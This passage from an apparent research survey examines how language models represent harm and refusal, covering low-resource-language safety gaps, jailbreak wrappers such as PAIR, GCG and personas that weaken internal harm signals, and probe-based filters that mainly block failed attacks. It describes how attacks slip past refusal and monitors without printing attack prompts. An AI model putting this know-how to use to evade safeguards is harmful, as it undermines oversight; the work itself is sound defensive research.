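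The cause of the failure probably differs by language. In Hindi, Qwen separates even hard negatives well and refuses only moderately less often, which fits a calibration failure. Swahili looks like a mixture, with a harm signal that is weaker and also falls short of whatever triggers refusal. For Amharic on Qwen, the evidence favours a recognition failure or a failure at an even earlier stage. Aziz and colleagues allow for such cases when they say that some settings may need new representation learning, although their title is more categorical.

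Other measurements also find weakening, and they disagree about how much. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct the translations of harmful prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and rewrite them for local contexts. They computed a difference-in-means vector for English, $r_{\mathrm{en}}$, and for each other language, $r_{\ell}$, and measured how much of the English one reappears:

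$$\text{retained share}=100\times\frac{r_{\mathrm{en}}\cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\mathrm{en}}\cdot r_{\mathrm{en}}}$$

A value of 100% means that harmful prompts in a given language move as far along the English direction as harmful prompts in English do, and 0% means that they don't move along it at all. At layer 16, the value was below 10% for every combination of language and model except Swahili on Llama, where it was about 27%. For Amharic on Llama, it was negative, at about −7%.

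Values that low would make the English direction almost useless as a classifier, which conflicts with the AUROCs Aziz and colleagues report for Amharic and Swahili. Different prompts may explain this. The English vector could also include differences in phrasing between the safe and harmful English prompts that don't occur in the other languages. Those differences would lower the retained share without any loss of information about harm.

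A probe that reads only the best layer for English, as in the hard-negative study, could understate what a model represents in other languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. At layer 30, which she used for English, the refusal direction for Bashkir was almost at right angles to the English one. The two were most similar around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction was closest to the English one around layers 20 to 25.

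Adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Harmful and harmless prompts also formed much less distinct groups in Bashkir and Tajik. As with Qwen 2.5 7B in Amharic, strengthening the signal did not restore reliable refusal there.

### When the model does not understand the text

In a *comprehension failure*, the model does not understand the request, so it cannot judge whether the aim is harmful. Safety examples won't help much until the model has learned more of the language.

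*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested this by asking models to summarise the goal of each harmful request in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The other models tested did better, at 60.1% to 94.7%. If the smaller models behave like Qwen 2.5 7B, many apparent safety failures in low-resource languages may start with the model failing to understand the request. However, a model might understand enough of a request to recognise danger without being able to summarise it correctly in English.

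Comprehension failures also distort the refusal rates. Aziz and colleagues told their automated judge to count irrelevant, garbled or wrong-language replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined. Ifebi and colleagues excluded replies that were very short, in an unexpected language or badly encoded, but a fluent reply about something else would still count as a successful attack. Both studies may therefore overstate how often models gave harmful help in the weakest languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, found more off-target replies in those languages than in English even for harmless prompts, which supports this possibility.

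A study that counts only harmful replies will treat a confused model as safe. In *Disentangling Language Effects*, reviewers examined 200 replies labeled non-harmful, all in Chinese or Hindi and from the four smaller models. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% avoided the request because of its language or failed to carry it out.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work with audio and images, scores understanding and refusal separately. It uses "alignment gap" for a harmful request that the model understood and answered, "comprehension gap" for one that it neither understood nor refused, and "reflexive refusal" for one that it refused without understanding the harm. Qwen's behaviour in Yoruba, where it refused harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate, could be an example of reflexive refusal.

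The most detailed separation of stages comes from content moderation in Chinese. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, altered the written form of characters in 980 texts while keeping them recognisable to people. In a separate check, readers identified 99.13% of the altered characters correctly, even without context. The researchers then had 12 models, including large commercial ones, write out the text as it appeared, recover the intended message and judge whether it was harmful. They assigned each error to the first stage that went wrong:

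| First stage to fail | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reading the visible text | 16.7% to 33.8% |
| Recovering the intended message | 9.6% to 14.6% |
| Judging the message | 26.5% to 38.9% |

The ranges depend on how closely a model's transcription had to match the reference. Altering the characters raised the share of harmful texts that models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of acceptable texts they wrongly flagged by 4.7 points. Models failed most often at judging the texts, but much of that failure has little to do with the altered characters. Before any alteration, the models chose the correct label out of four only about 65% of the time on a balanced subset of the texts, and human annotators initially disagreed quite often.

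These stages are based on what the models wrote, so they don't show where processing failed internally. The instruction to recover the message may also have prompted work that a model would not do when simply answering a user. The same sequence would still be useful for translated requests. A researcher could ask the model to translate each request into English and, in a separate run, read the harm probe on the original. If the probe labels a request harmless, a correct translation would suggest that the model failed to recognize the harm, while a badly wrong one would suggest that it never understood the request.

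If a probe labels a request harmful, that doesn't prove the model understood it. Bashkir, for example, has many Russian loanwords, so a model might recognise the word for a drug but miss what the sentence says about it. A probe trained to separate harmful requests from Alpaca prompts could then give the request a high harmfulness score because of that word alone. Hard negatives (harmless requests containing the same loanword) would show whether the model had understood more than the loanword.

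## Jailbreak prompts and the ranking of successful attacks

Many jailbreak prompts keep the harmful request as it is and surround it with a *wrapper*, such as a role for the model to play or a claim that the user has permission. Luo and colleagues tested whether an internal score that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones also identifies the wrapped requests that get a harmful answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attacks that worked tended to score as less harmful than the attacks that failed.

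Their study distinguishes harmful intent from realised success. *Harmful intent* belongs to the request and is the same whichever model receives it. *Realised success* means that a particular model gave a harmful reply, so it also depends on the model, how it samples its reply and who judges the result.

### The same goals, plain and wrapped

The score comes from attention patterns, not centroids. In each attention head, a token divides a fixed amount of attention between itself and earlier tokens. Luo and colleagues inserted three learned vectors ahead of the user's text, at the same place in every prompt, and measured how much attention the last prompt token paid to them:

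$$z_{\ell,h}=\sum_{j\in P}A^{\ell,h}_{qj}$$

Here $A^{\ell,h}_{qj}$ is the attention from the last prompt token $q$ to position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $P$ contains the three inserted positions. A classifier made of decision trees turned the readings from 20 heads into a score between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues trained it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and did not change it afterwards.

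The fixed position matters because a wrapper moves the request to a different part of the prompt. If the researchers had read attention at positions that depend on the prompt, the score could have changed just because the measurement position had moved.

For the main test, they took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench. Each goal appeared once in plain form and once inside one of five kinds of wrapper. They used each kind equally often for harmful and harmless goals, so a score that merely detected wrappers could not have separated the two classes. They then collected real replies to the prompts, without the inserted vectors, and Llama Guard 3 judged which replies were harmful. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

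| Measure | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals that produced a harmful reply | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| AUROC, harmful goals against harmless goals | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, successful attacks against failed ones | 0.128 | 0.220 |

An AUROC of 0.220 means that a randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 0.109 to 0.343, is entirely below the chance level of 0.5, so the reversal is clear even with 27 successes. The AUROC for plain prompts is based on only five successes.

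Wrapping lowered scores by 0.094 on average, and its effect on harmful goals was 0.257 lower than its effect on harmless ones. These estimates imply that the average score fell by about 0.22 for harmful prompts and rose by about 0.03 for harmless ones. AUROC dropped from 0.936 to 0.803. If the scores followed bell curves, this drop would mean that the gap between the class averages shrank from about 2.2 standard deviations to 1.2. Wrapping therefore made harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart, which a shift in the threshold alone would not explain.

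The reversal held in several checks. Luo and colleagues sampled five more replies per prompt, and the AUROC for success stayed between 0.202 and 0.252 under three definitions of success. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, counted only 14 successes, all among the original 27, and the AUROC was again 0.220. However, no person checked the labels.

Wrappers also made prompts longer, which reduced the share of attention going to the tokens before the user's text from 0.383 to 0.225. When the researchers divided by this share and retrained the classifier, the AUROC for success rose to 0.351, still below chance. This dilution may explain some of the reversal, but not all of it. A version that read attention without inserting any vectors gave 0.149.

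### A weaker harm signal in the attacks that worked

In a pure decision failure, the model represents harm equally strongly in successful and failed attacks, so the AUROC for success should be near 0.5. If attacks succeed because the model represents their harm more weakly, the AUROC should be below 0.5. Llama's AUROC of 0.220 therefore counts against a pure decision failure. It corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations between successful and failed attacks, again assuming bell curves.

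A filter threshold that Luo and colleagues set using harmless prompts classed 23 of the 27 successful attacks as harmless. Combining that label with Llama's harmful replies would make these 23 possible recognition failures. But the threshold also classed 42 of the 73 failed attacks as harmless, and Llama gave no harmful reply to those, so the result does not show that the model failed to recognise the harm in the successful attacks.

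The successful attacks may also have involved milder requests. Models are more likely to answer mildly harmful requests, and an accurate harm score would rank those requests lower, so the reversal could appear without any internal failure. The plain prompts showed the same reversal, which fits this explanation. Luo and colleagues partly controlled for it by holding constant each goal's plain score, its plain outcome and the kind of wrapper. Lower wrapped scores were still associated with success, so the plain score does not fully account for the reversal.

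The score may instead measure the model's inclination to refuse. It depends on attention from the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states group mainly by whether the model refuses. A measure of refusal would be lower for successful attacks. Luo and colleagues trained the classifier on harm labels, but in ordinary data the harmful prompts are largely the ones the model refuses.

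Scores taken from other models make both explanations more complicated. Luo and colleagues computed a score inside each of three models and tested it against each model's replies to the same 100 wrapped harmful prompts. The entries are AUROCs for success:

| Model supplying the score | Llama 3.1 8B's replies | Mistral 7B's replies | Qwen 2.5 7B's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.491 | 0.163 |
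| Mistral 7B | 0.292 | 0.470 | 0.190 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.172 | 0.386 | 0.078 |

Qwen's score separated successful attacks on Llama from failed ones at least as well as Llama's own score did. If the reversal came from something specific to Llama's internal state, Llama's score should have done better. Much of the reversal probably reflects properties of the prompts that several models respond to in similar ways, such as how openly harmful the request is.

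Mistral looks more like a case of decision failure. It gave harmful replies to 68 of the 100 plain harmful prompts and 70 of the wrapped ones, and its own score barely distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. Yet attention readings from Mistral and the other models tested separated harmful from safe BeaverTails prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.957. The same wrappers can therefore lead to different diagnoses on models of similar size (7 or 8 billion parameters).

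Luo and colleagues propose that wrapping a request in a jailbreak prompt weakens the features that a harm score relies on and separately changes whatever determines whether the model complies. If so, wrapping causes both the weaker signal and the harmful reply, and the weaker signal need not cause the reply. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not test it by altering the model's internal processing.

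Among the 95 harmful goals that had failed in plain form, 23 succeeded when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. A low wrapped score predicted these new successes fairly well (AUROC 0.254), but the change in score from plain to wrapped predicted them only weakly (0.421). The weak prediction could mean that the drop in the harm signal did not cause the successes. It would also fit a model that refuses above a fixed level of represented harm, since a request that starts near that level needs only a small drop to fall below it.

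### A filter that mostly blocks failed attacks

The reversal makes a harm score less useful as a filter. Luo and colleagues set a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, and in practice it blocked 5.7%. It also blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks (31 of 73) but only 14.8% of the successful ones (4 of 27). Blocking the failed attacks prevented no harm, because the model would not have answered them anyway.

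The filter reduced the number of harmful replies to wrapped harmful prompts from 27 to 23. The share of harmful replies among the prompts that passed rose from 27% to 35.4% because the filter had removed so many failed attacks. It stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have for the same number of blocked harmless prompts. With a looser threshold that blocked 11.1% of harmless prompts, it stopped 8 of the 27 successful attacks.

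Luo and colleagues estimate that the reversed ranking explains only 24% of the successful attacks that passed the stricter threshold. Another 53% would have passed even without a wrapper, because of the probe's ordinary insensitivity, and the remaining 23% passed because wrappers generally lower scores.

They also trained a new classifier on the same attention readings to predict whether an attack would succeed, instead of whether a prompt was harmful. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful prompts, with no goal appearing in both the training and test sets. Information about the coming reply was therefore available before the model produced its first token. Reversing the harmfulness score would have given 0.780, so the new classifier relied on much more than low harmfulness scores. A reversed score would also be useless as a filter, because it would block harmless prompts first.

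A classifier could do fairly well by recognising which wrappers usually work. Luo and colleagues tested whether theirs did more than this by comparing it with a simple baseline that was given each wrapper's actual success rate. The baseline scored 0.156 lower. When they left one kind of wrapper out of training, the classifier's AUROC on that kind was 0.875. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, it was less clear that the classifier added information beyond the wrapper's success rate, because 14 successes were too few to separate the effect of the goal from that of the wrapper.

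All five kinds of wrapper are fixed templates, and a classifier trained on them may not work on other attacks. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues collected 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes on hidden states to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes did well on attacks like those in their training data but transferred only to particular families of attack. Different attacks evidently succeed through different mechanisms, so a single number for "jailbreaks" can combine several of them.

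### Lower harmfulness across many kinds of jailbreak

In an earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) measured the harm signal in hidden states. They tested 25 kinds of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They asked ChatGPT to turn each request into a harmless one while keeping most of its words and structure, then computed a difference-in-means direction from the two sets. The matched wording should keep most differences in phrasing out of this direction.

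They measured the cosine similarity between the direction and the hidden state at the end-of-instruction tag, which follows the user's text. For most models, effective jailbreaks lowered the similarity well below its value for the plain requests. The effect was strongest on Vicuna 13B and much weaker on MPT 7B. The version published at EACL 2026 also concludes that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harm.

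However, Ball and colleagues made this comparison only for successful jailbreaks. Any text around a request might lower the similarity, even if it doesn't get the request answered, so the drop alone cannot explain why those attacks worked. Luo and colleagues filled this gap by comparing successful and failed attacks, though they used a different kind of score and mostly other models.

The kinds of jailbreak that caused larger drops were not consistently more successful. One kind, which places the request among several creative-writing tasks, produced one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen 1.5 14B, a kind that gives the model a malicious persona succeeded 97% of the time with a fairly small drop. This is compatible with the main result of Luo and colleagues, which compares individual prompts. Within each of their five kinds of wrapper, successful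 attacks had a lower average score than failed ones. A persona could make the model much more likely to comply with any request, while the requests with the weakest harm signal were still the most likely to succeed.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of jailbreak share a mechanism. For each kind, they computed a vector, the average change in hidden states from the plain request to the jailbreak version. Subtracting the vector for one kind usually stopped the other kinds too, leaving on average no more than 14% of previously successful attacks working. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working. Adding the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests made the models comply far more often than adding a random vector did.

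These experiments show that the jailbreaks shared a causally important component. They do not show that this component is the loss of the harm signal, because a vector from plain requests to jailbreaks contains everything that changed, including any direct push towards agreement. Ball and colleagues describe their evidence on harm suppression as correlational and suggest that some jailbreaks may work even though the model recognises the harm.

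### Differences between attacks and layers

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) compared seven attacks layer by layer on five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It appears to be the later version of a preprint, *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The two papers have the same seven authors, nearly identical abstracts and the same numbers of models and attacks, so they should not count as independent evidence.

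One of the probes from He et al. is a centroid probe that uses Euclidean distance at the last token. They built it from AdvBench requests and safe versions of those requests written by GPT-4. On Llama 2 7B, its accuracy on held-out plain prompts approached 99% after about the tenth layer.

The probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. This is weak evidence that the model failed to recognize the harm, because the probes were less accurate there than in later layers. On Llama 2 7B, attacks that hid the request inside nested stories, tables or code were classified as safe at every layer. Attacks from PAIR and from AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts through repeated variation, were classified as harmful in the final layers.

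He and colleagues interpret these labels as the model's perception of harm, but their own analysis suggests that the probe partly measured refusal. They found that the safe end of the direction between the centroids made words such as "Sure" more likely, while the harmful end favoured "cannot" and "Sorry". A "safe" label may therefore mean that the model was about to agree, as it would be in many successful attacks, whether or not it had recognised the harm.

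If the probe tracks whether the model will refuse, that also helps explain why some successful attacks stayed close to the harmful centroid. Some replies began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content anyway. Their prompts scored as much less safe on the probe than prompts the model answered directly, even when the attack had affected the model's attention heads to a similar degree. In these cases the probe correctly indicated that the model would begin by refusing. The attacks still counted as successes because the success label covers the whole reply, while the probe uses only the model's state before the reply starts.

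Chua and colleagues found that successful PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model went on to comply. In He and colleagues' PAIR example on Llama 2 7B, refusal words remained likely through the last layer. Both results would make sense if PAIR often produces a refusal followed by an answer. Checking the first sentence of each reply would show how often this happens.

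He and colleagues also measured two attention heads, one associated with refusing and one with agreeing. They report that every attack suppressed refusal and strengthened agreement, but their figures for Llama 2 7B show exceptions. On PAIR prompts and on GCG prompts, which end in an adversarial suffix, the refusal head was as active as on plain harmful requests, while the agreement head's activity rose from about −0.02 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is its usual value for safe prompts. An attack can therefore apparently succeed by strengthening the agreement signal without weakening the refusal signal.

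The movement of these heads correlated with the probe's "safe" readings (0.64 to 0.79, depending on the model). But He and colleagues identified the heads using words they had chosen with the probe's direction. That choice would itself produce some correlation, so the result adds little evidence that two separate measurements of the model agree.

### Harm signals at earlier tokens

A probe at the end of the prompt can miss information that was easier to detect while the model processed the request. Doda (2026) examined this in *Before the Last Token* with probes trained on the last prompt token of plain harmful and benign prompts. He tested them on Sorry-Bench requests outside the training data, first plain and then inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench. Each probe reduced the hidden state to 64 numbers before classifying it.

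Detection fell sharply on two of the three models when the requests were wrapped. One explanation is that 64 numbers were too few to preserve the relevant information, so Doda tried widths up to 1,024. He also built a detector that follows the hidden states across all of the user's text. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector labelled harmful:

| Test and detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo-3 7B |
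|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, last token | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Wrapped harmful requests, last token | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Wrapped harmful requests, last token, width 1,024 | 78.0 | 87.6 | 55.7 |
| Wrapped harmful requests, sequence detector | 98.1 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts, last token | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts, sequence detector | 9.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

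Widening the probe improved detection slightly on Llama, barely changed it on Mistral and worsened it on OLMo-3. A wider probe can preserve more of the hidden state, but it still learns from plain prompts which parts to use. Doda found that the direction separating missed jailbreaks from benign prompts lay almost entirely outside the subspace the original probes used. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length fell within that subspace, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the ordinary harmful-benign direction.

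Doda applied the same probes to every token in the missed prompts to see whether the missing signal lies at earlier tokens. He could locate the original request within the wrapper in 279 of the 696 missed prompts. In all 279, the probe labelled the request harmful at its own tokens, but the score fell below the threshold by the end of the prompt.

The probe also produced high scores partway through harmless prompts, so a high score at the harmful request does not show that the model had recognised the harm there. When each prompt was scored by its highest-scoring token, the probe flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the XSTest prompts averaged 0.998 by this measure, compared with 0.229 at the last token. The probe was trained on last-token states, and states in the middle of a sentence may score highly for reasons other than recognised harm.

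The sequence detector avoids choosing a single token. Doda reduced each hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as movement between a few unobserved states. One model learned from plain harmful prompts and the other from benign ones. For a sequence $Z$ of $T$ hidden states, the score compares its likelihood under the harmful model, $L_{+}(Z)$, with its likelihood under the benign one, $L_{-}(Z)$:

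$$s=\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{L_{+}(Z)}{L_{-}(Z)}$$

This detector caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, with fewer false alarms on XSTest. This result suggests that the wider sequence contains useful information that the last-token probes lacked, but that information may concern the jailbreak wrapper. XSTest prompts are short questions without jailbreak templates, so a detector that treated every long, unusual prompt as harmful would also do well on this comparison.

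Putting harmless requests in Doda's templates, as Luo and colleagues did with their own, would show whether his detector responds to the request or the template. Doda measured detection and did not compare answered attacks with refused ones. His result supports looking for a missed signal at earlier tokens, but it cannot establish whether any particular jailbreak is a recognition failure or a decision failure. He presents the sequence detector as a diagnostic tool, not a defence ready for use.

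### When a harm score stays high but still falls

These findings seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' observation that some suffix and template jailbreaks leave the harmfulness score high. Part of the conflict comes from different comparisons. Suppose that a score above zero means harmful, and that the average score is −0.5 for harmless prompts, 0.8 for plain harmful requests, 0.6 for failed attacks and 0.3 for successful ones. The successful attacks still score as harmful, even though they score lower than both the plain requests and the failed attacks.

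Evidence from individual attention heads is consistent with this pattern. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found heads in early layers that attacks suppress and heads in middle layers that stay strongly active even when an attack succeeds. Suppressing a few of the early heads was enough to produce jailbreak-like behaviour on requests that the model normally refuses. A head can stay strongly active in successful attacks and still be less active than in failed ones. In Luo and colleagues' data, the middle-layer heads separated harmful from harmless prompts moderately well (average AUROC 0.708) and ranked successful attacks below failed ones (AUROC 0.267).

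The kind of attack also matters, because a template can leave the request intact while persuasion and PAIR reword it, sometimes into a milder one. Luo and colleagues tested seven stronger attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, using Llama Guard 3 to judge success. The reversal was clear for GCG and AutoDAN (AUROCs of 0.19 and 0.20) but absent for PAIR and for an attack that fills the prompt with many example dialogues (both 0.48). Across all their comparisons, no confidence interval lay above chance.

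What a score measures also depends on the token where it is taken. Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the last instruction token, whereas the other studies mostly used the end of the prompt, where the model's inclination to refuse has a larger influence. The score at the last prompt token could therefore drop because the model is about to comply, even if the harm information is still present at the user's final word. Chua and colleagues suggest that some jailbreaks work this way, using the large angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions in late layers to suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present. If this were the only mechanism, a harm score unaffected by refusal would not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Luo and colleagues' reversal on the same Llama model suggests otherwise for template wrappers, unless their score also partly measures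 refusal.

Averaging over tokens creates a different problem, because the tokens of a 20-token request inside a 400-token prompt contribute only 5% of the average hidden state. A centroid probe that averages over the whole prompt, as Klerings and colleagues' does, would then mainly measure the wrapper. When Ball and colleagues built their harmfulness direction from token averages, the drop was smaller on every model except MPT 7B. This could mean that more of the harm signal survives away from the end of the prompt, or that the averaged direction measures it less precisely.

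Averages over prompts can also hide the difference between successful and failed attacks. Zhao and colleagues' positive scores for some jailbreaks show that those prompts resemble harmful requests, but not whether the successful ones resemble them less than the failed ones do. A researcher could test this directly by running a centroid probe on Luo and colleagues' 400 prompts, scoring each at both the last instruction token and the last prompt token, and comparing successes with failures within each kind of wrapper. If successful attacks scored lower only at the last prompt token, the reversal would mostly reflect refusal. If they scored lower at both, the case for partial recognition failure would be considerably stronger.

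## Whether refusal uses the signal that the probe reads

A probe can detect information about harm that the model doesn't use. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested three versions of each of four models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters: the pretrained base model, the developer's chat version, and a copy of the chat version that others had altered to stop it refusing. The best probe's AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on all 12 models and never differed by more than 0.013 between versions of the same model. Because the base models had no refusal training and the altered copies had lost their refusal mechanism, a high AUROC can't be evidence that refusal depends on the signal.

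Some of the signal that the probes read is probably phrasing, because they learned from AdvBench and Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer found that punctuation alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99 and removed the final punctuation from every prompt, but other differences remained.

Testing whether refusal uses the signal requires altering it, but different methods disagree about which direction in the hidden states carries it.

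### Two harm directions in the same layer

Llorente-Saguer read the hidden states of the four chat models in two ways. One used only the last prompt token, as Arditi and colleagues did in their work on refusal. The other combined all the tokens of the text by keeping the largest value that each number in the hidden state took across them. For example, if the first number is 2, 7 and 4 at three successive tokens, the combined vector starts with 7. For each reading, he found a direction that separated 100 harmful prompts from 100 harmless ones.

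The two directions were on average 73° apart within the same layer, a cosine similarity of about 0.29. The harm directions in these models were typically about 88° from a random vector, so the two directions overlapped only a little more than unrelated ones would. A small part of the angle may come from the different fitting methods, since one direction was a difference in means and the other was optimised to rank the prompts correctly.

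He then removed the last-token direction from the hidden states and fitted new probes to what was left:

| Chat model | Angle between the directions | AUROC at the last token, before and after removal | AUROC over all tokens, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 84.7° | 0.991, 0.719 | 0.929, 0.949 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 72.2° | 0.988, 0.802 | 0.990, 0.991 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.3° | 0.999, 0.601 | 0.996, 0.997 |
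| Gemma 3 1B | 63.3° | 0.994, 0.729 | 0.996, 0.997 |

Removing the direction hurt detection at the last token but not over all the tokens. Both results follow largely from the geometry. Removing one direction from a vector at an angle $\theta$ to it leaves a fraction $\sin\theta$ of the vector's length. The all-token harm signal was at 73° to the removed direction, so about 96% of its length was bound to remain ($\sin 73^\circ \approx 0.96$).

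The fall at the last token was also close to inevitable. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and $\hat{d}$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, removing $\hat{d}$ leaves:

$$\Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat{d})\,\hat{d}=0$$

The two classes then have the same average in the training data along every direction, so a new linear probe has very little to work with. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each reading concentrates the harm signal along one direction. But this fall would occur even if the model represented harm in many different ways, because the difference in means adds them together. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since elsewhere in the study he reports 0.813 for Llama in what appears to be the same test.

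The angle is the more important finding. Each direction also classified the hidden states from the other reading, with average AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.940. This is possible because AUROC depends on the gap between the classes relative to their spread. A direction 73° from the difference in means captures only 29% of the gap, but that is enough to separate the classes if the prompts vary little along it. Good classification therefore doesn't identify a unique harm direction or show which one the model uses.

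A researcher who removed the last-token direction and saw no change in behaviour might conclude that the model ignores harm, even though most of the signal along the other direction remained. Zhao and colleagues' centroid probe and Klerings and colleagues' version could also easily be measuring different directions in the same model.

Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the model has two separate representations of harm, and the angle doesn't show that it does. Each number in the combined vector can come from a different token, so the vector may not match any hidden state that the model computes. The last prompt token carries information about the coming refusal. The two directions could reflect the same representation, or one direction could mostly measure harm and the other refusal.

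### Fifty-five categories of harm

Harm also covers very different things, and a model might represent fraud and violence separately. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 categories of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They worked mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and read the output of its attention units. They trained each probe on 10 harmful prompts from its category and 10 harmless ones from Alpaca.

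Average accuracy was 0.90 on test data from the same sources. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, the researchers used 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school maths problems, and labelled a prompt harmful if any of the 55 probes did. Average accuracy across layers fell to 0.65, compared with 0.60 for similar probes on the residual stream and 0.50 for guessing. Most of the errors were harmful requests that the probes missed, even though one would expect a rule that needs only one probe out of 55 to raise many false alarms. The middle layers were more accurate than average.

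The 0.90 figure may be too high. The researchers held out 10% of the data, which would be two prompts per probe if they split it by prompt. If they split it by token, tokens from the same prompt could have appeared in both the training and test data.

Despite the number of categories, the 55 directions were nearly parallel. In almost every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence of one dominant harm direction, but the shared harmless class could have produced it too. Suppose that all the harmful prompts differ from Alpaca by the same vector $s$, and that each category adds its own vector of length $r$, at right angles to $s$ and to the other categories' vectors. The similarity between any two category directions is then:

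$$\cos(d_j,d_k)=\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2+r^2}$$

If $s$ is five times as long as $r$, the similarity is 0.96. The calculation is the same whether $s$ represents harm or just the style of the harmful dataset.

Other results from the study make it plausible that the probes respond to style. When the researchers grouped the directions by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader types of harm no better than chance. In a separate set of texts, the weapons probe at one layer and the data theft probe at another shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". At least some of the probes had evidently learned something other than their category.

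### Harm directions through OLMo's training

In an exploratory report posted to the online forum LessWrong in 2026, Maruyama and Pace tracked similar directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They used 39 saved versions of the model, from the start of pretraining to the final chat model. At layer 15 of each version, they computed a centroid for each of seven categories of harmful prompts from BeaverTails and one for harmless prompts from Alpaca.

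The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the start of pretraining, before the model could understand any of the prompts. An untrained network still gives different words different hidden states, and differences in vocabulary were enough to separate the two datasets. Probing an untrained copy of a model is therefore a useful control, similar to a text-only baseline.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. This lowered the AUROC early in training to between about 0.6 and 0.8, and it rose unevenly as training continued. They also tested how well the probe ranked harmful requests against the cleaned versions with the same sentence structure, which Wang and colleagues had not reported for their probes. The untrained model was close to chance, at about 0.5 to 0.7, and the AUROC rose more steadily with training. Of their tests, this one gives the best evidence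 that the model learned something about harm beyond the vocabulary and phrasing of the datasets.

The seven directions never merged into one. Violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs stayed fairly close to one another, while privacy violations stayed furthest away. Maruyama and Pace conclude that the model represents harm along several related directions. But some of this pattern already appeared in the untrained model, so it partly reflects which words the categories share. As in the 55-category study, every direction also used the same Alpaca prompts, which would make the categories look more alike.

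The directions also rotated during training, most sharply when developers began training the base model on example conversations. Llorente-Saguer found a more extreme case in Gemma 3 1B, where the chat model's direction was 73° from the base model's. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the chat model's own direction detected 75.1% of harmful prompts, while the base model's detected only 17.5%. In the other three model families, the shift was between 17° and 39°, and the base model's direction still worked well.

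When Maruyama and Pace added the Olmo directions to the final chat model, those from late pretraining affected refusal modestly and those from after pretraining affected it much more. Both sets had separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in the model versions they came from, so good separation did not predict a strong effect on behaviour. The earlier directions may have had weaker effects only because they no longer lined up with the final model's representations. Chat training may also have added refusal information to the later directions, which would make them better at causing refusals but no better at measuring harm.

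### Amplifying recognition with refusal switched off

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tried to separate recognition from refusal more directly in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They identified a small set of attention heads that refusal depends on. Their *recognition axis* is the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts when those heads are turned off. Their *execution axis* represents what the heads add on harmful prompts beyond what they add on harmless ones.

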